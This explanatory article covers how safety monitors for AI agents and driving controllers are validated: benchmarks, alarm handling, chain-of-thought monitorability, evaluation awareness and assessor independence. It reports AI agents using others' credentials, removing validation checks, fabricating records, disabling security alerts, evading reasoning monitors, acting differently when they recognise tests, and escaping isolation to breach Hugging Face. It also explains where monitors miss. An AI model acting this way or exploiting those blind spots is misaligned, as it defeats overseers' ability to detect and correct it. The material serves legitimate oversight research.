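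*Tether* (2026) tests a monitor that enforces formal rules on two collections of simulated tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 simulated Linux computers, 88 main tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has ten simulated production systems, more than 340 main tasks and 81 side tasks.

The number of side tasks can limit a claim about a monitor more than the number of transcripts does. Pairing every main task in MonitoringBenchHonest with each of the four side tasks would give 352 transcripts, and a monitor that caught every attack would seem to miss fewer than 1% of attacks. But if its success depends mainly on the type of side task, the test covers only four cases, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for new types is 53%. With 81 side tasks, the bound is 3.6%. Both bounds assume that the side tasks are a fair sample of the harm agents might do.

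Testers also need to decide in advance how to score alarms on failed attempts, such as when an agent tries to delete the backups but lacks permission. They could count such an alarm as correct or false.

A finished transcript does not change after a monitor raises an alarm, so only a test with a live agent can show whether the agent takes a safer route when the monitor blocks an action. Replaying transcripts can also exclude some cases. *Tether* reran the recorded steps in its own copies of the environments and left out any transcript that needed an outside service it could not imitate. If harmful runs use such services more often than harmless ones, the remaining transcripts under-represent harmful runs.

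Results for different agent monitors are hard to compare. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four systems that enforce rules on agents, each introduced with its developers' own benchmark. As a minimum standard, it proposes a simple check of whether the agent changed a record when the task called for no change, or failed to change one when it should have. A more elaborate monitor should do at least as well as this check on the same transcripts.

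### From an alarm to a human response

An alarm from an offline monitor helps only once a person acts on it. GovAI examined what AI companies publish about how people handle these alarms for the agents the companies use internally, and found information from only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies run their monitors on constructed attack transcripts and check which transcripts are flagged.

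Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and employees flag only the 20 most obvious cases. A monitor that flags those 20 and 30 of the other 80 catches half of the misbehaviour, but the company can truthfully report that the monitor flagged every case that employees flagged.

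GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from these figures. It recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of constructed attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
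5. make the constructed attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives an end-to-end detection rate. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, and its monitor flags 95% of attack transcripts. Later filters discard a fifth of the flagged transcripts, so 76% of the attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 85% of those:

0.90 × 0.76 × 0.85 ≈ 0.58

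The company could publish a detection rate of 95% while 42% of attacks led to no response. A perfect monitor would raise the share of attacks that led to a response only from 58% to 61%. Removing the filters would raise it to 73%, but reviewers would then have to read all the false alarms that the filters now discard.

The calculation assumes that attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored activity. If the unmonitored 10% consists of model-training jobs, and half of all attacks happen there, the end-to-end rate falls to 32%. This is a good reason to report the monitored share for each type of deployment, as GovAI asks.

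A company can measure the later stages together by mixing constructed attacks into the ordinary review queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers escalate 65 of 100 attacks, the 95% interval for the escalation rate is about 55–74%, or 50–66% after multiplying by the monitored share. Reviewers who know they are being tested would probably read more carefully, which would make the result too high.

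Detection may also come too late. If a quarter of the detections in the example come after the damage is irreversible, monitoring can prevent at most 44% of the harm, counting each attack equally.

The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside assessors access to internal resources, including its monitoring systems.

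### Do constructed attacks resemble real ones?

The value of the other figures depends on GovAI's fifth recommendation, because detection and escalation rates are informative only if the constructed attacks resemble real ones. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) warns that the choice of attacks can mislead evaluators, and uses the term "legitimacy argument" for an explicit case that results on test attacks support a conclusion about deployment.

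Real incidents are one source of more realistic cases. OpenAI built evaluations from incidents with its long-running model and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in production. This result concerns the model, not the monitor, but it suggests that the cases reflected real problems in production. However, cases drawn from incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

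OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change tasks and environments and adapt their approach until a model misbehaves. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment (whether models behave as intended), OpenAI says these agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such runs can serve as test cases for monitors, but they cannot show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the auditors search for it.

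The same post describes an internal agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A test set of only deliberate sabotage would exclude cases like this, although losing security alerts is just as serious when it results from a misunderstanding.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this text may find evidence of a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. Researchers call a model monitorable if a monitor can predict relevant facts about the model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

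Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which applies them to a newer model, describes three types:

- An intervention test changes the input, observes whether the model's behaviour changes, and asks whether the monitor can infer the influence from the reasoning.
- A process test uses problems with a known set of solution paths and asks whether the reasoning reveals the path taken.
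- An outcome-property test asks whether the reasoning reveals a known property of the output, such as whether an action might be harmful.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of these evaluations on 12 models. The monitor received the reasoning and some context but not the final answer. If it had seen the answer, it could have judged that directly, and the test would not have measured what the reasoning adds.

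One common score multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). A monitor with 80% detection and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that always raises an alarm scores zero, and one that raises an alarm at random half the time scores 0.25. Some papers report the square root instead, which turns 0.72 into 0.85 and the random score into 0.5, so readers need to know which version a paper uses. The score also doesn't show the balance between missed detections and false alarms. A monitor with 90% detection and a 20% false-alarm rate would also score 0.72.

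These tests need examples of the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect. In the only public outcome-property dataset, DiffusionGemma had the chance to misbehave but never did, so the monitor's miss rate remains unmeasured.

In an intervention test, a user might ask a question and add that the answer is probably 1020. If the model answers 1020, it may have followed the hint or worked the answer out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) explains how MonitorBench, a 2026 successor to the OpenAI evaluations, corrects for this ambiguity. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 80, or 75%. MonitorBench divides the share of the 80 runs that the monitor flags by this 75% and caps the result at 1. Flagging 48 runs gives a score of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and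 flagging 60 gives the maximum score of 1.

But the monitor could score 1 while flagging the wrong 60 runs. It might flag the 20 in which the model would have answered 1020 anyway, and only 40 of the 60 in which the hint caused the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that testers observe the model's answer with the hint, but whether the hint caused that answer depends on what the model would have said without it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) instead labels each question separately. It removes the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word, and counts the hint as the cause only if adding it changes the answer to the hinted one. This gives each question a clear label, but models in ordinary use often choose their words with some randomness.

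A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is most useful when the model has to write that reasoning down to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests this with a version of the OpenAI score that counts only cases in which the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. It still reports failures in these cases, so showing that a task requires written reasoning does not establish that a monitor will find the relevant part of it.

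Google DeepMind has a measure that takes less work and needs no intervention. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models' reasoning was rated highly on difficult benchmarks. The researchers present the method as a complement to stress tests, since a model that is trying to mislead could still produce clear reasoning that looks complete.

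An OpenAI-led team tested how well models can control their written reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the benchmark has more than 13,000 tasks and that the 13 models tested succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. Low scores are reassuring, but they cannot replace a test of the monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that how this kind of control relates to monitorability depends on which control task and which evaluation researchers compare. Newer models may also differ. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that one of them evades reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests.

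MonitorBench lets testers give a monitor only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. If adding the reasoning barely improves the monitor's performance over actions alone, a safety claim should not depend on the model continuing to write out its reasoning.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could bias results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an Anthropic model and others, distinguishes two forms. A model that recognises its surroundings as simulated may act more recklessly than it would on real systems, so a test would overestimate misbehaviour. If the model recognises an alignment test, it may behave better than usual, and the test would underestimate misbehaviour. Most of the models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether internet services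 such as GitHub were simulated.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour on similar real tasks. The test measured whether agents heed warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures.

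The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen provides stronger evidence than this correlation. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

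OpenAI's December post links the gap to metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. Models that did this often heeded warnings more in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test helped to rank models even though its scores were too low to use as forecasts. The evidence for the ranking is limited because there were only six models and the test cases only roughly matched the real ones.

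Other tests had the opposite result. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested awareness of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested this awareness. But in one episode, a model noted that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test's objective was for it to pour a liquid, and poured it. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation that the guessed objective matters more than the awareness itself.

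Evaluation awareness can also inflate the score of a monitor that reads reasoning. Suppose testers take their harmful transcripts from tests like this one and their harmless transcripts from production. With the rates above, a monitor that flagged any mention of a test would catch 57–84% of the harmful transcripts and raise false alarms on 5–24% of the harmless ones, without recognising harm. The same shortcut can inflate scores when familiar and unfamiliar images come from different sources. Testers can avoid this problem by taking harmful and harmless transcripts from the same environment and checking that mentions of testing are equally common in both.

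Counting a model's mentions of being tested does not reveal awareness that it does not write down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often these mentions occur in safety tests and in deployment, but cautions that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely without mentioning a test. Anthropic's 2026 risk report also accepts that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

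### Replaying real work

Starting from real conversations can make tests less recognisable. OpenAI removes identifying details from production conversations and has a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates tool responses using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls, so the agent can take different actions from those in the log.

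*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these replays as in production, while rates in traditional tests varied widely. The replays also helped to predict how often a new model would misbehave. Among categories of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the replays had smaller errors than predictions from the previous production rate in 8 of 11 cases, and smaller errors than predictions from deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. These samples are small. If the replays and the previous production rate were equally good predictors and the categories were independent, the replays would have the smaller error in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

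OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent responses from the imitated tools can still reveal that the environment is artificial. Replays are most useful for measuring a monitor's false alarms, because they supply many realistic harmless transcripts. Serious misbehaviour is still rare in them, so testers need constructed attacks to measure misses.

Outsiders have no access to a company's production conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection. In tests by OpenAI, 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual production rate. Such predictions can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they are too imprecise for planning a review team's work. The monitor in the rare-hazard example had a precision of about 1%. If the assumed hazard rate were wrong by up to a factor of 11 in either direction, the true precision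 could be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 10%.

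## Does a result still hold when the monitored system changes?

Developers often retrain driving controllers and replace language models while leaving the monitor as it is. Repeating a full validation for every new version is expensive, so engineers would like to reuse the monitor's old results. A simple formula seems to allow this:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

The hazard rate is how often the monitored system creates a situation that would end in an accident without the monitor. Suppose a controller does this once every 10,000 km and the monitor prevents 99% of the accidents. The car then crashes once every million km. Demonstrating that crash rate directly with 95% confidence takes about 3 million km of driving without a crash. Measuring the hazard rate and the monitor's failure rate separately takes about 30,000 km without a hazard, plus 300 simulated hazards that the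 monitor handles without a failure. The combined confidence is somewhat lower, at 90% or more, because either bound could be wrong. If the company then retrains the controller, it seems to need only another 30,000 km of driving.

Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". Coverage is an average over the hazards that a particular controller creates, so retraining the controller can change the coverage even if the monitor stays the same.

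### Five versions of one controller

To test whether this happens in practice, Terrosi and colleagues saved a driving controller at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same lidar braking monitor. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios in CARLA, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The table compares the two best versions, from stages 2 and 5.

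| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the stage 5 controller crashed 31% less often on average than the stage 2 controller. Adding the monitor reversed the order, with stage 5 averaging 0.174 crashes per km and stage 2 averaging 0.154. Both differences held at every level of traffic. Engineers who reused the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for stage 5 with the monitor, which is 39% too low.

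They would have had no warning from an earlier update. Between stages 1 and 2, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km in default traffic, but coverage stayed at 0.76, so the formula worked. The false-alarm rate would not have warned them either, because it fell only from 0.7% to 0.6% between stages 2 and 5.

The paper reports no margins of error. Even if only 100 trips per version had ended in a crash, a fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 would probably not be due to chance. The rise in crashes with the monitor is less certain. If all 2,400 trips ended in a crash, the rise in the average is about 2.4 standard errors, and the rise in default traffic could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that coverage can fall than that the whole car became less safe.

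### How a better controller can lower coverage

The table illustrates how this can happen, using invented figures per 1,000 km that roughly reproduce the default-traffic results. In this example, the monitor prevents 90% of crashes with obstacles straight ahead, but only 20% of crashes with vehicles that cut in from the side.

| Type of hazard | Stage 2: hazards | Stage 2: crashes with monitor | Stage 5: hazards | Stage 5: crashes with monitor |
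|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 400 | 40 | 150 | 15 |
| From the side | 100 | 80 | 140 | 112 |
| Total | 500 | 120 | 290 | 127 |

Coverage falls from 76% to 56% because training has removed most of the hazards that the monitor handled well. Removing those hazards would not by itself make the car less safe. If the hazards from the side had stayed at 100, coverage would still have dropped to 62%, but crashes with the monitor would have fallen to 95. The car becomes less safe only if the new controller creates more hazards of a kind that the monitor handles badly, or makes one kind harder to handle. A controller that learned to drive faster might do both. Terrosi and colleagues report only total crashes, so their results don't show which hazards increased.

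The car was so immature that even the best version crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. Their test method also let the monitor prevent crashes but never cause them. On a real road, a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that trigger emergency braking. This would be another way a better controller could make the car less safe. The study shows that this effect exists, but not how common it is. It concludes that a safety argument cannot assume the effect is absent, and that engineers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component.

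They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would worsen the loss of coverage. It plausibly could, because the controller would learn from the alarms to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects, but not the ones it misses.

### A monitor that might be perfect

A version of the shortcut does work for one kind of monitor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex system backed up by one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might have been able to argue that it had no design faults.

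Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The main system and its backup can both fail on the same demand only if the main system fails and the backup has a flaw. Whether the backup has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing that it has one does not change the probability that the main system will fail on this demand. Multiplying the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup has a flaw therefore gives a cautious estimate of the probability that both fail. It is cautious because it assumes a flawed backup fails every time the main system does.

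Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems to find how often both will fail. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, they will usually fail together more often than once in a million, because demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other.

For a monitor that watches a system continuously, the bound becomes:

accident rate ≤ hazard rate × probability that the monitor is imperfect

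This formula has the same form as the original shortcut but no longer includes coverage. A perfect monitor handles every hazard, so it doesn't matter which ones the controller creates, and retraining the controller changes only the first factor. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for failures in anything the two share, such as a sensor. In their example of a two-channel protection system, the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which gives 1 in 100,000. Allowing another 1 in 100,000 for shared causes doubles the total.

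The probability of imperfection describes an assessor's uncertainty about one design. If it is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the monitor prevents every accident and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and might prevent none. Every car with the same monitor would have the same flaw, so a larger fleet does not average out this risk.

A single observed failure disproves the claim that a component is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the component must then be replaced entirely. The lidar monitor in the CARLA study contains no machine learning, but even at its best it failed to prevent about a quarter of the crashes. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, so the bound shows no benefit from using it. Estimating its benefit requires measuring its coverage with each controller.

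Perfection also means only that the monitor applies its rule without error. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had thought such readings implausible and assumed they would come from a faulty data connection. The readings were real, but the monitor followed its specification and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments. Littlewood and Rushby treat how well a rule matches the danger it stands for as a matter of reliability, because the match can be better in some situations than in others. A new controller can change how often those situations occur, so even a perfect monitor may need retesting.

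Learned monitors rarely qualify for even the narrower claim, because they have no complete specification that engineers could use to prove them correct. Tests also usually find misses, and any miss shows that the monitor is not perfect. A simple component around a learned monitor may still qualify. For example, engineers might be able to prove that a software gate blocks every connection to an address outside an approved list, whichever language model makes the request.

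### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable.

Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol comes from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user. It flagged 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a difference too large to be chance. However, flags for searching for credentials were more frequent for Astra, so the mix of problems changed as well as the total.

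OpenAI tested monitorability with the evaluation suite that Guan and colleagues released in December 2025, with some additions. The same monitor, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, judged both Astra and Sol, so a change in the monitor cannot explain the results. Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the model's written reasoning, and also when it read everything, as it does when OpenAI monitors Astra in actual use. Astra was more monitorable when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. Some of that gain was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but the monitor's errors on Sol's cases also contributed.

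Most of the decline in the reasoning results came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two, including one on destructive actions. A setting that changes how much a model writes can therefore affect a monitor's miss rate.

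These results make the count of 34 flags for Astra against 73 for Sol harder to interpret, because a monitor can flag only what it detects. OpenAI doesn't report detection rates for this simulation, but suppose, for illustration, that the monitor detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, and that every flag was correct. Sol would have misbehaved about 91 times and Astra about 57 times, but the undetected cases would have risen from 18 to 23. With Sol's rate at 80%, Astra would have more undetected cases than Sol if its own rate were below about 65%, but it would have misbehaved as often as Sol only if its rate were below 40%. It would therefore take a larger drop in detection to overturn the conclusion that Astra behaves better than to overturn the conclusion that less misbehaviour goes undetected.

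OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, and this wider coverage could make up for a lower detection rate. But OpenAI warns that if similar declines continue in future models, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

One earlier finding suggested that training would help, but within months it no longer held for a newer model. In the benchmark study of models' control over their written reasoning, reinforcement learning greatly reduced that control, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. In Astra, it increased that control. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 had followed them only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

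It is still uncertain why Astra's control over its reasoning changed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the change in control. However, Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's later study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked less transparent reasoning to architecture, along with greater capability, training methods and efforts to save computing. Both claims could be true, because a model's control over its reasoning and the transparency of that reasoning are different measures.

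### Which changes call for a new test?

A retest should follow any change that could alter the hazards, the monitor's ability to observe them or the effect of an alarm, whether or not a regulator requires retesting.

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Retraining or replacing the monitored system | Coverage and false alarms with the new version |
| Settings that shorten or hide a model's reasoning | Miss rate of any monitor that reads the reasoning |
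| New tools, permissions or a higher top speed | Coverage, including new kinds of hazard |
| The monitor's model, instructions, threshold or inputs | Both error rates |
| New users, roads or harder tasks | Both error rates in the new conditions |
| Brakes, fallback controller or human review | Share of alarms that prevent harm |

Harder tasks are on the list partly because *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that models' reasoning was consistently less monitorable on them. It also notes that monitorability often levels off or declines with extended training, so testers need to use the final version of a model rather than an earlier one from the same training run.

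Giving a monitor more information can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, but 51% when it also received the full written reasoning. The published account gives neither the number of records nor the reason for the decline. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the effect of extra information can differ between monitors. The institute also warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots. This is the problem of shared difficulty, which prevents engineers from multiplying two failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

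When only the monitor has changed, engineers can replay old records through the new version. OpenAI did this with the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitor in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful regression test, but it covers only one incident, which the company already knew about, and only the behaviour of the agents involved at the time. When the monitored system changes, testers need examples of the hazards that its new version creates.

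A first check can be small if it only has to detect a large drop in coverage. Suppose coverage used to be 76%, and engineers test the new controller on 100 independent hazards. They decide beforehand to halt the release if the monitor prevents fewer than 69 accidents. If coverage hasn't changed, they will halt it by mistake about 4% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 57%, they will halt it about 99% of the time. Small drops from a high level are harder to detect. If coverage has fallen from 99% to 97%, there is still about a one in five chance that the monitor will fail on at most one of 100 hazards.

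Engineers can also record the type of each hazard. In the invented example, they would see hazards from the side rise from 100 to 140 per 1,000 km and could predict the lower coverage from the monitor's known performance on each type. The prediction would fail if the new controller made hazards of one type harder, for example by approaching them faster, or created a type that nobody had tested.

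## What makes a validation independent?

OpenAI built its new monitor, chose the Hugging Face incident as a test, replayed it through the monitor and published the result. Business Today also relays OpenAI's account of an incident in September, in which the monitor flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection in live use is better evidence than a replay, but in both cases outsiders have only OpenAI's own account to rely on.

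### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can describe the testers, their test cases, their method or their freedom to publish, and a validation can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

Independence of people and money means the testers don't report to the team that built the monitor and don't gain from a good result. Independence of test data means the developer neither chose the test cases nor saw them beforehand. Independence of method means the testers decide what to measure and how to score it. The choice of scoring rule strongly affects the result, as the pedestrian experiment showed. Independence of publication means the testers can report unfavourable findings without the developer's approval.

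Selective publication can make an otherwise sound test misleading. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of hazards, and its developer commissions five tests, each using a different set of 30 hazards. Any one test has about a 4% chance of finding no misses, but the chance that at least one of the five finds none is about 20%. If the developer publishes only a test that found no misses, readers will wrongly conclude that the miss rate is below 10%, with apparent 95% confidence.

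### A developer's test on a public dataset

A developer that tests its own guardrail on public prompts is not independent in people or money, and is only partly independent in data. Other people wrote and labelled the prompts, but the developer chose which collection to report and may have trained or tuned the guardrail on it. The developer also chooses the threshold, how to count replies without a verdict, and whether to share the result.

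A public dataset lets outsiders repeat the test, as Young did with ten guardrails. They can also find errors in the labels, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for images.

However, outsiders need the monitor as well as the data to repeat a test. According to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that trust in a result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it. She said this requires enough access to the model, which open weights help provide. Young could test those ten guardrails because their developers had released them. Nobody outside OpenAI can download its internal monitor, so outsiders could not check its miss rate even if the company published every test transcript.

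Secret test sets make the data more independent but allow less outside scrutiny. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement that keeps the evaluator's prompts hidden from Google.

### Grades of independence in engineering

Safety engineers require more independence when a failure could cause more harm. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D. The rating depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved can avoid the harm. The standard sets out three kinds of confirmation measure. A confirmation review checks a key document, a functional safety audit checks whether the team followed the required process, and a functional safety assessment evaluates whether the product achieves functional safety.

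Each measure has a minimum grade of independence. The last column shows where each grade applies to the functional safety assessment.

| Grade | Who may carry out the measure | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended only, but if done, by someone other than the author of the work | ASIL B |
| I1 | Someone other than the author | Not used |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior | ASIL C |
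| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product | ASIL D |

A review of the hazard analysis needs grade I3 whatever the rating, presumably because an underestimated hazard would weaken every requirement that follows from it. An AI company whose monitoring team also runs the validation would reach I1 at best.

IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, sets how independent an assessor must be at each of its four integrity levels. Level 1 requires at least an independent person, level 2 an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, the stricter option is more appropriate if the design is novel or complex, or if the developers have little experience with similar designs. Most learned monitors would meet at least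 one of those conditions.

Neither standard always requires an outside company. An I3 assessor can be an employee, as long as the people who want to release the product have no authority over the assessor. The grades mostly concern people, not data or method. Neither standard requires the assessor to publish, but IEC 61508 gives assessors access to everyone involved in the safety work and to all relevant information and equipment. Without that access, an assessor from another organisation may learn less than a colleague from another department.

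Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes two assessment paths in a newer specification for AI systems, ETSI TS 104 008. The provider can review the results itself and record whether the system conforms, or external auditors can examine the assessment reports and evidence. Both paths use automated measurements as evidence, and events such as a model update can trigger a new round. This would suit monitors, which need retesting when the monitored system changes. However, external auditors who only read the provider's measurements would still depend on the provider for their data.

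### Outside organisations with inside ties

An outside organisation may still depend on the company it assesses. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

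METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a weaker financial tie. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses their products without paying for all the computing power. METR disclosed that this access, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.

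Short deadlines limit the choice of method. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Someone testing a monitor with too little time to construct new attacks might rerun the developer's attack transcripts instead.

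### The review of OpenAI's internal monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

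According to CNA, the review aimed to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or get around the monitoring. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model cannot answer either question.

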